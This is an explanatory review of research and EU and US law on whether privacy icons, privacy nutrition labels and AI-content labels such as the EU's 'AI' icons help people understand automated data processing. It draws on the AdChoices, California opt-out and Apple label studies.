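# Do standardized icons and labels improve public understanding of automated processing?

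## What icons, labels and permission dialogs are, and how their effect is measured

In automated processing, software handles information without a person dealing with each item. For example, a shop's website records which pages a visitor opens, a phone sends its location to a weather service, and a bank's program scores a loan application. People don't see most of this processing of their information, and governments and companies have looked for short, standardized ways to tell them about it.

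An icon is a small standardized picture that stands for one fact about how software handles data or content. For example, many web browsers have long shown a padlock beside the address to mean that the connection is encrypted. A privacy label is a short standardized table or list of an app's or site's data practices, modeled on the nutrition table on food packaging. App stores now show these labels. A permission dialog is a prompt that asks a person to allow or refuse access to data or an action, as when a newly installed map app asks for the phone's location. The dialog interrupts people and requires an answer, whereas they can ignore an icon or a label. Two newer kinds of label concern AI. An AI-content label marks an image, text, sound or video that someone made or altered with AI. An AI-system label is a standardized summary of facts about an AI system, such as its purpose, data, test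 results or certification.

Icons, labels and permission dialogs all compose their disclosures from a fixed list of terms or symbols. This makes comparison possible, since two apps that both collect location get the same entry. It also requires that the thing described stay the same long enough for the entry to be true. That is reasonable for much ordinary software, since whether an app contains code that uploads the address book doesn't change until the next update.

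AI models fit the assumption less well. The kind of model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, and nobody writes its behaviour down as rules. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on a smaller chosen set of examples or on ratings of its answers. This changes the numbers again, and with them the model's tone, its skills and the requests it refuses. After that, the model's behaviour can change even if the numbers stay the same. A company that builds a product on the model writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, such as to answer only questions about train tickets. These instructions are part of the context, which is everything the model receives when it answers, including earlier conversation,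 documents and tools. The same model answers differently in a different context, and because most products pick each word partly at random, it may answer differently even when the context is identical. European lawmakers already treat training and context as separate points of control. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists refusal training, prompt design and output filters as separate items among the safeguards it suggests against AI-made sexual abuse images.

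Labels for such systems can therefore carry process claims, about how people build or run the system (for example, that a person reviews each decision), and behavioural claims, about what the system outputs (for example, its error rate). New instructions can quickly make a behavioural claim false without affecting the process claim.

### Why anyone wanted something shorter than a privacy policy

European law, like much consumer law elsewhere, relies on mandated disclosure, in which organisations must tell people what they do with personal data and people then decide. In practice, organisations do this through privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. *What's in an Icon?*, by Rossi and Palmirani, reviewed the reasons around 2019. Lawyers write the policies for other lawyers, chiefly to satisfy the duty to disclose. The texts are long, unbroken blocks that use vague phrases such as "we may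 collect information about you". They also appear while people are trying to do something else, so people experience them as an obstacle. The paper rejects the explanation that people simply don't care, citing surveys in which Europeans say they want to be informed. Those surveys are weaker support than they seem, because people can easily say this to a pollster whether or not they mean it.

Food labels offered a model because they list the same rows in the same order, so shoppers can compare two packets without studying the recipes. But research on food labels also found problems. *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), summarises an FTC workshop that year at which the marketing researcher Elizabeth Howlett described two studies of icons on the front of food packages. Objective icons reported facts about the food,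 and evaluative icons judged it. The objective icon informed people best when they assessed a single product online, but the evaluative icon worked best when they stood before stocked shelves in a laboratory and had to choose the healthier of two similar products. Howlett also described a "health halo", in which shoppers who see an accurate low-sodium claim wrongly conclude that the food is low in fat as well.

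Nutrition labels can list nutrients in grams, but privacy labels have no agreed unit for how bad it is to share an address book with advertisers. At the same workshop, the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg reported trouble deciding how much weight to give each feature of a privacy policy in a single grade.

Some scholars would abandon mandated disclosure altogether. The best known are Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who wrote a 2014 book on its failure. These critics object that simpler language cannot help people who do not read at all. Rossi and Palmirani reply that about two thirds of legislation still relies on information duties and that disclosures could be much better. The first point shows only that disclosure is entrenched. The second is an empirical claim, and testing it requires some agreement on what counts as an improvement.

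### The steps from notice to outcome

The psychologist Michael Wogalter presented the Communication–Human Information Processing model to the FTC workshop. In this model, a source sends a disclosure through a channel to a receiver, who has to notice it, pay attention to it long enough to take it in, understand it, reconcile it with existing beliefs, and be motivated enough to act. Four steps are enough for most purposes, and each has a usual measure.

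| Step | Usual measure | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the disclosure | Notice rate | Eye tracking; recall and recognition questions afterwards |
| They understand it | Correct answers, and the time taken to reach them | A quiz on the content; tasks such as comparing two products |
| They use it in a decision | Choice made | Experiments with and without the disclosure; records of real behaviour |
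| The result is better | Outcome for the person or the public | Follow-up data, such as later borrowing or illness |

A disclosure can fail at any of the four, and success at one step guarantees little about the next.

Whether people notice a disclosure depends on things other than its wording, such as when it appears and how often they have seen it. Rebecca Balebako ran two experiments with a quiz app, one on participants' own phones and one on a simulated phone, and varied only when the privacy notice appeared. In both, people who saw the notice before downloading the app were significantly less likely to answer questions about the notice correctly than people who saw it after installation. People also pay less attention to a prompt or warning they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. A notice rate from a single laboratory session will therefore tend to overstate how often people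 would notice a disclosure they saw every day.

From here on, comprehension means giving correct answers about what a disclosure says, not noticing it, liking it or feeling informed. Under the American standard ANSI Z535.3, a safety symbol is acceptable if at least 85% of participants understand it correctly and no more than 5% make a critical confusion, meaning a misreading that could lead them into danger. A symbol that 90% of people read correctly therefore still fails if the remaining 10% take it for its opposite. Response time is also a useful measure, but only among correct answers, because a quick response may come from a clear label or from a reader who has given up.

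Quizzes also vary in how much understanding they test. Susan Kleimann, who redesigned mortgage disclosures for the US government, tested her drafts in 18 rounds of interviews in English and Spanish, then compared them with the existing forms in a study of 858 people at 20 locations. Participants had to compare loans and choose between them as well as answer questions. In Kleimann's view, comprehension requires applying information to one's own situation, well beyond finding it on a form. A study that only asks "does this app collect your location?" while the label is on the screen measures something closer to the ability to find information.

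Understanding, in turn, need not affect a decision. Adair Morse had payday lenders give customers their cash in envelopes printed with either the loan's cost in fees or its annual percentage rate. Only the envelopes showing fees reduced later borrowing. Choices can also change when the content of a notice has not, so a change in choices is weak evidence of understanding. In an online experiment by Idris Adjerid, people disclosed more sensitive information under a highly protective privacy notice if they had just seen a weaker one than if they saw the protective notice first.

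Outcomes are the furthest from the label and the hardest to attribute to it. Ginger Jin, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Economics, described studies in which mandatory posting of restaurant hygiene grades led to cleaner restaurants, higher revenue and fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Those results don't establish how much of the change came from diners reading the grades and how much from owners cleaning up before an inspection. A label might do good by changing what owners do, even if few customers understood it. Disclosure can also do harm, even when the figures are truthful. After some authorities began publishing death rates for heart surgery, doctors reported picking healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher bills.

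### Why asking people is a poor substitute

The easiest way to evaluate a label is to ask people whether they read it, found it clear or feel confident that they understood it, but their answers can be unreliable. In Mariea Grubbs Hoy's study of an allergy medicine advertisement, 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk disclosure, but eye tracking showed that most had not read it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had assumed the text contained things they already knew or risks too small to matter. They felt informed because of what they already believed, and a disclosure has to correct those beliefs when it contains a surprise.

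Ratings can also improve when knowledge does not. Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues cut a 17-page consent form for an asthma trial to five pages, made a video from the short version, and randomly assigned 76 asthma patients to one of the three. Patients who got the short form or the video reported more engagement than those who got the long form, but all three groups did equally well on a knowledge test. With only about 25 people in each group, the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, a designer who had collected only the ratings would have reported better understanding without evidence of it.

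Signatures and clicks are also poor evidence that people have read a disclosure. In a laboratory study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, every participant signed an information sheet about privacy rights and payment. The sheet also invited them to initial a line if they wanted to hear about future paid studies. People who received the sheet at their desks were much more likely to initial the line than people who received it at the payment window, a large difference in reading that the signatures did not show.

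None of these three studies measured confidence in an icon or privacy label itself, so they support caution only by analogy. Self-reports are still useful, since only Hoy's interviews could explain why people had skipped the text.

### The legal duties

Two European laws set most of the duties at issue. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to disclose that they make such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amendments. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists the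 transparency and automated-decision rules among the parts affected. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, found that a first compromise text among member governments appeared to drop the change to the structure of the article on automated decisions. Those governments settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come, so the existing duties still apply.

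The AI Act adds four more in its Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set them out as follows:

- Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
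- Providers must give AI-generated images, video, audio and text a machine-readable mark.
- Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to sorting by biometric features.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

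An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other deadlines in the Act but, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes, did not change this date. Systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to comply, but only with the marking duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

Article 50 requires the information to be "clear and distinguishable". In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets "clear" as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible. This corresponds to the first two steps in the table above, though the Commission sets no pass mark like ANSI's. Under the guidelines, a notice buried in the terms of use is not enough, because users often don't read them, and neither is a blanket line such as "Services on this website use AI". The Commission also warns of habituation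 in the form of "banner blindness". It recommends standardized visual indicators on the ground that they reduce mental effort and are easier to recognise, a claim researchers can test.

The GDPR took a similar approach a decade earlier. Article 12(7) allows organisations to combine the required information with standardized icons that give "a meaningful overview of the intended processing", and requires those icons to be machine-readable when they appear on a screen. Article 12(8) empowers the Commission to decide what the icons should convey, but the Commission appears never to have used that power. Rossi and Palmirani were still waiting for its directions around 2019, and Linkomies, in *GDPR data protection icons could enhance transparency*, wrote that it had taken no steps towards official icons while several groups developed their own sets. Linkomies adds that a single European set is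 hard to agree on because culture and existing icons influence how people interpret a picture. Grafenstein, Kiefaber and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy icons as a component of effective transparency and controls*, identify another obstacle, which is that privacy information has to be both truthful and easy to understand. The EU moved faster on AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code published on 10 June 2026, includes an official icon in three variants that deployers may choose to use.

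## Tests of whether people recognise what an icon means

A recognition test shows people an icon and asks what it means. Researchers decide whether to show the icon alone or on a realistic web page, and whether to put words beside it. They also choose between an open question, which people answer in their own words, and a list of possible meanings, which people rate from "definitely" to "definitely not". Open answers come closer to what people would think on seeing the icon, but researchers have to sort them into right and wrong. A list is easier to score, but it can suggest meanings that people wouldn't have thought of themselves.

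Privacy icons have no pass mark like the American one for safety symbols, which is 85% comprehension. In *Which Properties Has an Icon?*, Rossi and Lenzini reviewed the icon sets designed for data protection and found that researchers had evaluated only a minority. The tests generally had 10 to 20 participants, who were high school or university students and mostly from one country. Tests this small can reveal a bad design, but they can't establish that a design is good. A symbol that 70% of the public understands would still reach 85% in a group of 20 about one time in ten, by chance.

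### AdChoices

Thousands of companies use AdChoices, a small triangle around a lower-case "i" that appears above online ads tailored to a person's browsing. Clicking it leads to information about this practice and a way to opt out. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, has required its members to show the icon since 2010.

Even before then, researchers had signs that a symbol would not be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, began its *Online Behavioral Advertising "Icon" Study* in 2009. It showed an internet panel symbols with two- or three-word phrases above an ad. The two symbols that had done best in earlier focus groups were an asterisk shaped like a person and the "Power I", which reminded people of information links and of an on/off switch. Neither had a major advantage in the panel, and the Forum concluded that each depended on the phrase beside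 it.

In 2012 Leon and colleagues published *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?*, an online study of 1,505 people who saw the disclosures while doing another task. Half remembered the ads, but only 12% correctly remembered the words attached to the ads. According to the trade publication MediaPost, 45% of participants mistakenly thought "AdChoices" was meant to offer advertising space for sale, about the same share as for the control phrase, "Sponsor ads". "Why did I get this ad?" and "Learn about your ad choices" conveyed the disclosures' purpose better.

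Many people also misunderstood what a click would do. Cranor (2022), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented these figures to California's privacy agency. With the label "AdChoices", 56% expected more ads to pop up, 45% expected a page for buying ads, and only 27% expected a page where they could opt out of tailored ads. With "Configure Ad Preferences", half expected the opt-out page.

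People learn many symbols through use, so a first reaction may be an unfair test of an icon. A gear now means "settings" to most people, though nothing about a gear suggests it. The AdChoices icon has had plenty of time to become familiar. ClickZ's *AdChoices Icon Under Scrutiny as DAA Seeks New Director* (2012) reported that 25 of 48 people in a Carnegie Mellon study had never seen it. *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles* (Habib, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reported that only 40 of 280 people surveyed around the start of 2020 recalled seeing it. More than half expected it to lead to more information about something, and six expected choices about targeted advertising. The two samples differ too much to show that recognition fell, but nothing in them suggests that it rose. The industry had run education campaigns in the United States and Europe, and Habib and colleagues could not tell whether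 the message was poor or too few people had received it.

### California's opt-out icon

Since January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let residents tell companies to stop selling their personal information. The draft rules required a link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" or "Do Not Sell My Info" and allowed an optional button. Before the state chose a design for the button, Habib and colleagues ran a series of tests to find one.

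The researchers began with 11 designs meant to represent choice in general, opting out, or "do not sell". In the first test, with 240 people, arrows leaving a box or circle mostly failed to suggest opting out, and a file folder with an arrow made people think of folders. The clearest design was a toggle, the sliding switch used in phone settings, with a tick on one side and a cross on the other. People linked it with accepting or declining something, but the picture didn't show what.

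The dollar-sign designs show why researchers should not simply ask people which icon they like best. When participants saw all the designs together, a crossed-out dollar sign was the clear favourite for "do not sell my personal information", chosen by 39%. In the next test, with 280 people, researchers showed some participants a coloured version of that icon without words. Twelve thought it meant that something was free, six that the site didn't accept cash, and only one that selling wasn't allowed. People who can match an icon to a meaning they already know may not be able to work out that meaning from the icon alone.

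Words worked better, provided they made clear what was being sold. Among the 139 people in that second test who saw an icon next to "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", 43% expected some kind of choice about the sale of their data, and this share did not differ significantly between icons. Habib and colleagues also tested link texts without icons on 540 people. When the text did not mention information, as in "Do-Not-Sell Choices", 18 of 45 people thought the sale concerned a physical product.

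In the main experiment, each of 1,468 people saw one of 23 combinations of icons and words, some with only an icon or only words, on the page of an invented online shoe shop. Of those who saw the blue tick-and-cross toggle beside "Privacy Options", 93% thought clicking would definitely or probably lead to choices about how the site used their information. This was the highest score, but "Privacy Options" scored about as high with a different icon or none, and the differences were not significant. For choices about the sale of data, "Do Not Sell My Info" without an icon scored highest, at 82%.

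The toggle icon increased misunderstanding when it stood next to "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". With that pairing, 40% of people thought a click would definitely or probably give the site permission to sell their data. The odds of this misreading were about five times as high as for the same words without an icon. People apparently mistook the icon for a working switch. The misreading appeared only when the researchers listed that outcome and asked about it, so the list may have suggested it.

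In February 2020 the California Attorney General's office published draft rules with a design of its own, a red toggle that closely resembled the iPhone's on/off switch. Habib and colleagues tested it on 421 people against their own toggle and a version of the state's design with a larger cross, placing each one next to the words "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". They showed each design in red to some people and in blue to others, and asked everyone an open question about what would happen if they clicked.

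| Design | People | Expected a page with choices about the sale of their data | Thought a click would allow the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' toggle with tick and cross | 137 | 21.2% | 7.3% |
| State's proposed toggle | 134 | 11.9% | 28.4% |
| State's toggle with a larger cross | 132 | 7.6% | 22.7% |

More than a quarter of the people who saw the state's toggle thought it meant the opposite of what the state intended, a mistake that would lead them to avoid the link that protects them. The change in shape caused the difference in understanding, though a designer might have thought it too small to matter. Color made little difference in most comparisons.

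The winning toggle was not very clear either. About 55% of answers were correct, including those that the researchers classed as half right, such as expecting the opt-out to take effect at once. That is well below the 85% that a safety symbol needs. Another 7.3% of answers gave the opposite meaning, which would exceed the 5% limit on dangerous misreadings. The comparison is only rough, since nobody gets hurt by misreading a privacy link and it is harder to predict what a click will do than to name a hazard. The general public would probably do worse, because all the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were younger and better educated than Americans in general. In each study, between 23% and 48% of them had studied or worked in computing.

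*CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing*, a later report by the research team, records that the Attorney General's office dropped the red toggle from its draft rules of March 2020. In December 2020 the office recommended the researchers' blue toggle, but kept its own wording beside it, "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". Those words had led 40% of people to expect the opposite result when the researchers asked. "Privacy Options", the label that worked best with the toggle, covers privacy choices in general, and almost nobody who read it thought of the sale of data.

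### Why legal ideas are hard to draw

California needed an icon for only one right, but European law would need dozens, most of them for things that nobody can see. Rossi and Lenzini list the properties that make an icon understandable, and several of these depend on the idea rather than the artist's skill. People need to be able to picture the idea and to know it already, and the drawing has to stay close to the meaning. A map pin does well on all three counts, because a location is a place and people have used maps. Profiling, in which software uses personal data to judge or predict things about a person, does badly because it has no visible form and many people have never heard the word used in this sense. A picture of a person beside a chart could just as well mean health records or a salary.

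Icons for negations, conditions and rights are even harder to understand. In 2013, a draft European Parliament report on what became the GDPR included six icons that companies would have had to display. One meant that a company collects no more personal data than it needs for each purpose. Critics found the icons unintelligible, and lawmakers dropped them.

Rossi and Palmirani tried a more systematic method for their Data Protection Icon Set, which they describe in *Can Visual Design Provide Legal Transparency?* (2020). They started from a formal model of EU data protection law, drew one sign for each basic concept, and combined the signs into icons. Every icon for a right contains an upward-facing hand, for example, and the icon for the right to withdraw consent combines the signs for "right", "withdraw" and "consent". Because each sign has a defined meaning in the model, software can also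 read the icons, as the GDPR requires. The set includes an icon for profiling. The system makes the icons consistent, but it gives readers more to learn. Readers are unlikely to guess that the hand means a legal right, and repeating it across icons helps only those who know its meaning.

Rossi and Palmirani tested whether people could make out the shapes of the icons in the set and understand what they meant. Rossi and Lenzini, one of whom designed the set, think the results give a first indication of good and bad design choices but do not generalise. So the tests do not settle whether the public would understand the profiling icon.

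The designers have a reasonable defence against poor scores. The GDPR provides for icons in combination with written information, and Rossi and Palmirani say that symbols whose meaning is not evident have to be learned. In their view, an icon succeeds if it helps someone find the right paragraph in a long policy. Rossi and Lenzini add that many tests have shown icons without any context, which understates how well people would understand them in use and leads researchers to discard icons that might work. This is a good argument for testing icons inside real policies, as later experiments did, but an icon that only works beside its explanation cannot inform someone who skips the explanation.

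Grafenstein and colleagues spent five years combining law, visual design and research on how people use software. They produced more than 150 privacy icons for policies, cookie banners and dashboards, but called the set non-exhaustive and wrote that they "haven't arrived". Rossi and Lenzini say an icon set should ideally be complete, but warn that too many icons overload people. A set this large can hardly meet both criteria. Food labels avoid the problem by using words, such as "salt".

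### The EU's icons for AI-generated content

The three icons that the European Commission published with its code of practice in June 2026 consist mainly of the capital letters "AI" rather than a drawing. The basic icon has only the letters, another adds the word "GENERATED", and the third adds "MODIFIED".

According to the European Commission's guidance page *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, "generated" is for content with no human-made elements and no human editorial control apart from the prompt, such as an invented video of a politician. "Modified" is for existing human-made content that someone partly changed with AI, such as a real photograph with a politician's face swapped in. Deployers can use the basic icon whenever AI played a part, or add their own words, as in "voices generated with" followed by the icon. An image that AI generated and a designer then retouched by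 hand seems to fit neither "generated" nor "modified" exactly, which leaves the basic icon, the vaguest of the three.

Letters are easier to understand than an invented symbol, but unlike pictures, they can need translating. The code prescribes the English abbreviation unless national language laws rule it out, and the added words can need translating too. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has already announced a set of the icons in Slovenian.

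When the European Commission released the second draft of the code in March 2026, the drafters called the icons "rough first iterations" that they would "preferably" test before the final version. In the annex to the final code, the Commission says that user tests in several member states covered trust, how authentic the content seemed, and whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icon. All the designs scored high on noticeability, it says, and those with a text label did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. On its guidance page, the Commission makes the broader claim that performance improved "across all measures" when a text label accompanied the basic icon.

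According to the annex, the findings and methodology will be made public, but as of early December 2026 no report appears to be available. The published information therefore lacks the number of participants, the countries, the scores and how the researchers asked their questions, which made a large difference in California. The annex also cites respondents who said that explicit text reduces ambiguity, but their opinion of the label doesn't show that they understood its meaning. Some of the gain in noticeability could come from size, if the versions with an extra word were larger than those without.

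The main result is still credible because it agrees with the research on AdChoices and on California's icon. The code's drafters state that the label shows where content came from, not whether people can trust it. By that definition, someone who concludes from "AI MODIFIED" that the event in a photograph never happened has made a critical error. The summary doesn't report how many people made errors of this kind, which is what a reader would most want to know, or how many could tell "generated" from "modified".

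### Recognition and attention

In a recognition test, the participant is already looking at the icon. Habib and colleagues drew an orange rectangle around theirs on the shoe shop's page so that nobody would miss it. This was sensible because they wanted to compare meanings, but the scores apply only to people who notice the icon.

In a separate study for the Attorney General's office, members of the same team showed people a screenshot of a website with an icon or link for opting out of the sale of their data, asked them about a nearby link, and then removed the screenshot. Fewer than half accurately recalled the opt-out icon or link, although the question had just directed them to that part of the page. If they had interpreted the icon as well as participants in the 421-person test did, only about a quarter would have both noticed it and roughly understood what it did. This figure is only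 an illustration because it combines two samples. For people busy with something else, the 12% who remembered the words attached to ads in the study by Leon and colleagues is probably a better guide, although people can notice a phrase and then forget it.

An icon's size, position and color also affect whether people notice it, and the EU code includes placement rules to help with this. The label has to be recognisable at once, without a click or sustained attention, and the code suggests putting it in the top right corner of an image or video. In a video, it has to appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. These rules address a weakness of AdChoices, but the European Commission has not said whether participants in its tests saw the icons while scrolling through ordinary posts or on a screen that showed little else.

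## Experiments on whether labels improve understanding of a policy

An icon conveys one fact, but a privacy label can contain dozens. Researchers therefore usually test a label by giving it to some people, giving others a different version of the same policy, and asking everyone the same questions. The scores depend on the label, what the comparison group reads, whether people can look at the label while they answer, and whether the label contains the answers.

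### The first privacy nutrition label

Patrick Gage Kelley, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, designed the first privacy label modelled on food packaging, with Joanna Bresee, Lorrie Cranor and Robert Reeder, and they published it in 2009. Such a label was needed because privacy policies take so long to read. Kelley (2012), in *Thesis Defense Slides*, cites an estimate that each person would need 244 hours a year to read the policies they come across.

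The label, which the team refined with five focus groups, is a grid. Its ten rows list types of information, such as contact details, cookies and location, and its seven columns list ways of using or sharing it, such as marketing, profiling and passing it to other companies. Each cell holds one of four symbols, which show whether the use always happens, happens unless people opt out, happens only if they opt in, or never happens. Whoever fills in the grid has to pick a symbol, so they can't hedge that a company "may" share data, as a lawyer writing a policy can. Stronger colours mark more intrusive practices, so readers get a rough impression of a company from the look of the whole page.

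In 2009 the team tested the label on 24 people in a laboratory. Participants found information faster and more accurately with the label than with an ordinary policy, and enjoyed the task more. In 2010 Kelley, Cranor and two colleagues compared five formats on 764 people from Mechanical Turk. According to Privacy Patterns, an online catalogue of designs for privacy, 188 people saw the full grid, 167 saw a shorter grid, and 169 saw a short text that used the same standard terms. Another 162 saw a company's full policy, and 78 saw a layered policy, in which a brief summary leads to the full text. Everyone looked for information in a policy and compared companies, which took about 15 minutes.

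All three standardized formats did better than the full policy and the layered one. The short text did so without a grid, so much of the benefit must have come from the standard terms and the brevity, and less from the resemblance to a food label. Kelley also credits the definitions of the terms and the clear marking of information that a company does not collect or use. The Future of Privacy Forum included the study in *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010), a collection for Congress and federal agencies.

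McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, an overlapping team, had found less encouraging results a year earlier. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* tested 749 internet users on ordinary policies, layered policies and a bulleted report in standard wording. None of the formats let people reliably work out companies' privacy practices. People answered faster with layered policies but made more mistakes, probably because they took the summary for the whole policy. Better readability scores did not lead to better answers. The two studies are compatible, since a format can be better than a bad policy and still leave many people with wrong answers.

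### Apple's label and a coloured grid

Apple began requiring privacy labels for new apps in its store in 2020, and Google followed in 2021. Apple's label is a list, with a compact view that sorts data under the headings "Data Used to Track You", "Data Linked to You" and, for data that the app doesn't tie to a user's identity, "Data Not Linked to You". A "See Details" link opens a much longer list of the data the app collects for each purpose, such as analytics or third-party advertising. The information has the structure of a table, but because it is shown as a list, readers have to work out how it fits together as they scroll.

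Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable*, turned the list back into a table, with purposes across the top and 14 categories of data down the side. A red cell means the app collects the data and links it to the user's identity, blue means it collects the data without linking it, and grey means it does not collect the data. A paler shade means this applies to only some kinds of data in the category, and tapping the row shows which. The team kept Apple's terms to test the layout alone.

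The experiment had 200 participants, all iPhone users in the United States. Half saw Apple's label and half saw the grid. On their own phones, participants viewed the labels of two real apps, the game Candy Crush Saga and the payment app Venmo, on a copy of the App Store page. They then answered six multiple-choice questions about each app on a computer, such as "Does this app link Diagnostics data to your identity?", and could consult the label throughout.

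People with Apple's label got an average of 5.08 of the 12 questions wrong (58% correct), while people with the grid got 2.68 wrong (78% correct). People with the grid were also faster, taking about eight and a half minutes instead of eleven. They did significantly better on five questions and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other six.

The most instructive question was whether the app collected location data for third-party advertising. With Apple's label, about 90% of people answered correctly for Candy Crush, which collected it, but fewer than 40% answered correctly for Venmo, which did not. Apple's label lists only what an app does, so a reader has to open the detailed list, check every place where the entry could be, and infer from its absence that Venmo does not use location for advertising. A reader who has not found the entry may not have scrolled far enough. In the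 grid, the same reader finds the cell and sees that it is grey. Kelley had already named the marking of uncollected data as one reason for the success of the 2010 label, and this experiment shows how much can depend on it. This matters in practice because people who worry about privacy often want to know what an app does not do.

Long lists also caused errors. One question asked for every type of data Venmo used for analytics. The six correct answers were spread over two sections of Apple's label, and none of the 100 people who used it found all six. For Candy Crush, where the answers were all in one section, 55% found them all.

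About 30% of the grid's readers missed that Candy Crush collected approximate location for advertising, compared with about 10% of those who saw Apple's label. Readers had to tap open a row in the grid to find this, and more than half of those who got it wrong never tapped it. Some people also misread the colours, and the team acknowledges that the design could exclude people who are colour-blind or use screen readers.

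A better layout did not teach people what the terms meant. Only 49% of participants picked the right definition of "Data Not Linked to You". For "Data Used to Track You", 53% of those with Apple's label chose correctly, compared with 33% of those with the grid, perhaps because the grid shortened the phrase to "Tracking" and listed it among other purposes. Apple uses "tracking" to mean sharing identifiable data with other companies to personalise advertising. When the researchers described an app that used a person's location to show nearby shops, only 6% recognised that this was not tracking in Apple's sense. Someone can therefore answer a quiz correctly by finding "Tracking" on a label and still misunderstand what the app does. Because all the labels use the same vocabulary, a misleading term will mislead people wherever it appears.

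Definitions may help. The grid had information buttons, and of the 28 people who tapped the one for tracking, 18 later chose the right definition, compared with 15 of the 72 who did not tap it. Some of that gap is probably due to differences between the people who tap such a button and those who don't.

These scores are near the best one can expect from either label, because the researchers removed 15 people for careless answers or for hardly using the labels, and wrote all 12 questions so that the label contained the answer. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that app-store labels may address only about half of people's privacy questions. If the grid's readers answered 78% of that half correctly, they would get correct answers to about four in ten of their own questions. This rough calculation assumes that people's own questions are as easy to look up as the researchers'.

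### Six British trials

Phone users in the American experiment could see the label while they answered. The British government funded a harder test, in which participants answered questions after leaving the website they were asked about. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) describes six online experiments with 7,953 people, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and region. Participants looked at an invented company's website, and in five of the experiments the main measure was their score on eight multiple-choice questions. They knew in advance that questions would follow, and they earned about 10 pence for each right answer.

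Icons or summaries appeared in four of those five trials, with very different results.

| Text | People | What the comparison group saw | What the team changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop's terms of sale | 1,812 | A link to the terms | Put four key terms with icons on the page | 33.9% more |
| Privacy policy of a pet-insurance comparison site | 1,867 | A paragraph of key points and a link to the policy | Set out the key points as captions to seven icons | 6.8% more |
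| Social network's privacy policy | 1,867 | The full policy of about 1,900 words | Added icons to headings, the contents list and some concepts | 7.7% fewer |
| Phone contract | 2,442 | The full terms of about 1,400 words | Cut the terms to 700 words and put a summary table on top | No significant change |

In the shop trial, a summary of four terms with icons raised the average score from 3.4 to 4.6 out of eight. The trial cannot isolate the effect of the icons, because no group saw the same four terms without them. A scrolling box with the full terms, readable without clicking a link, raised scores by 26.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from showing some text to people who would otherwise have seen none. The icon summary raised scores by 80.7% on questions about the four terms in it and did not reliably change scores on the others. It also did not lead more people to open the full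 terms.

The pet insurance trial is a better test of the icons themselves because the comparison group already had the key points on the page. The icon summary raised scores by about a quarter of one question, but it also lowered people's trust in the company and their interest in its product. The team suspects that the icons made it clearer that the company could earn money from personal data, since one of them contained a money symbol. If that is right, the lower trust was a sign that the summary worked. A company choosing its own format would still have a reason to prefer the paragraph.

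The social network's policy had icons added to it, but its text was no shorter. Readers who saw the icons scored about a quarter of a question lower. The team's explanation is that people already had too much to take in and the icons gave them more. Two other additions, short stories about a character called Sam and boxes in which readers could opt in or out, did not improve understanding either.

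For the phone contract, cutting the text by half did not significantly improve scores. The summary table raised scores by 7.3% on the five questions it answered and lowered them by 6.9% on the three it did not. Readers of the table were more confident that they had understood the terms and trusted the company more than the comparison group did, although overall they knew no more. In a trial with a room-rental site's terms, using shorter words and sentences did not improve understanding either, which agrees with what McDonald and colleagues found with readability scores.

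*How Short Is Too Short?*, by Gluck, Schaub and colleagues, tested privacy notices for fitness trackers that left out practices most people already expect, in the hope that readers would pay more attention to the rest. The short notices did inform people, but leaving out the expected practices sometimes made people less aware of them and did not make them more aware of the practices that remained.

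People's confidence that they understood a policy barely predicted whether they did. In the pet-insurance trial, the Behavioural Insights Team asked people how well they had understood the policy before giving them the quiz. Their answers had a correlation of 0.02 with their scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the social network trial, the correlation was 0.12. It was somewhat stronger among the iPhone users in the American study, especially with the grid, probably because they could check their answers against the label. But people with Apple's label still rated their confidence at 4.29 out of 5 on average while getting 42% of the answers wrong.

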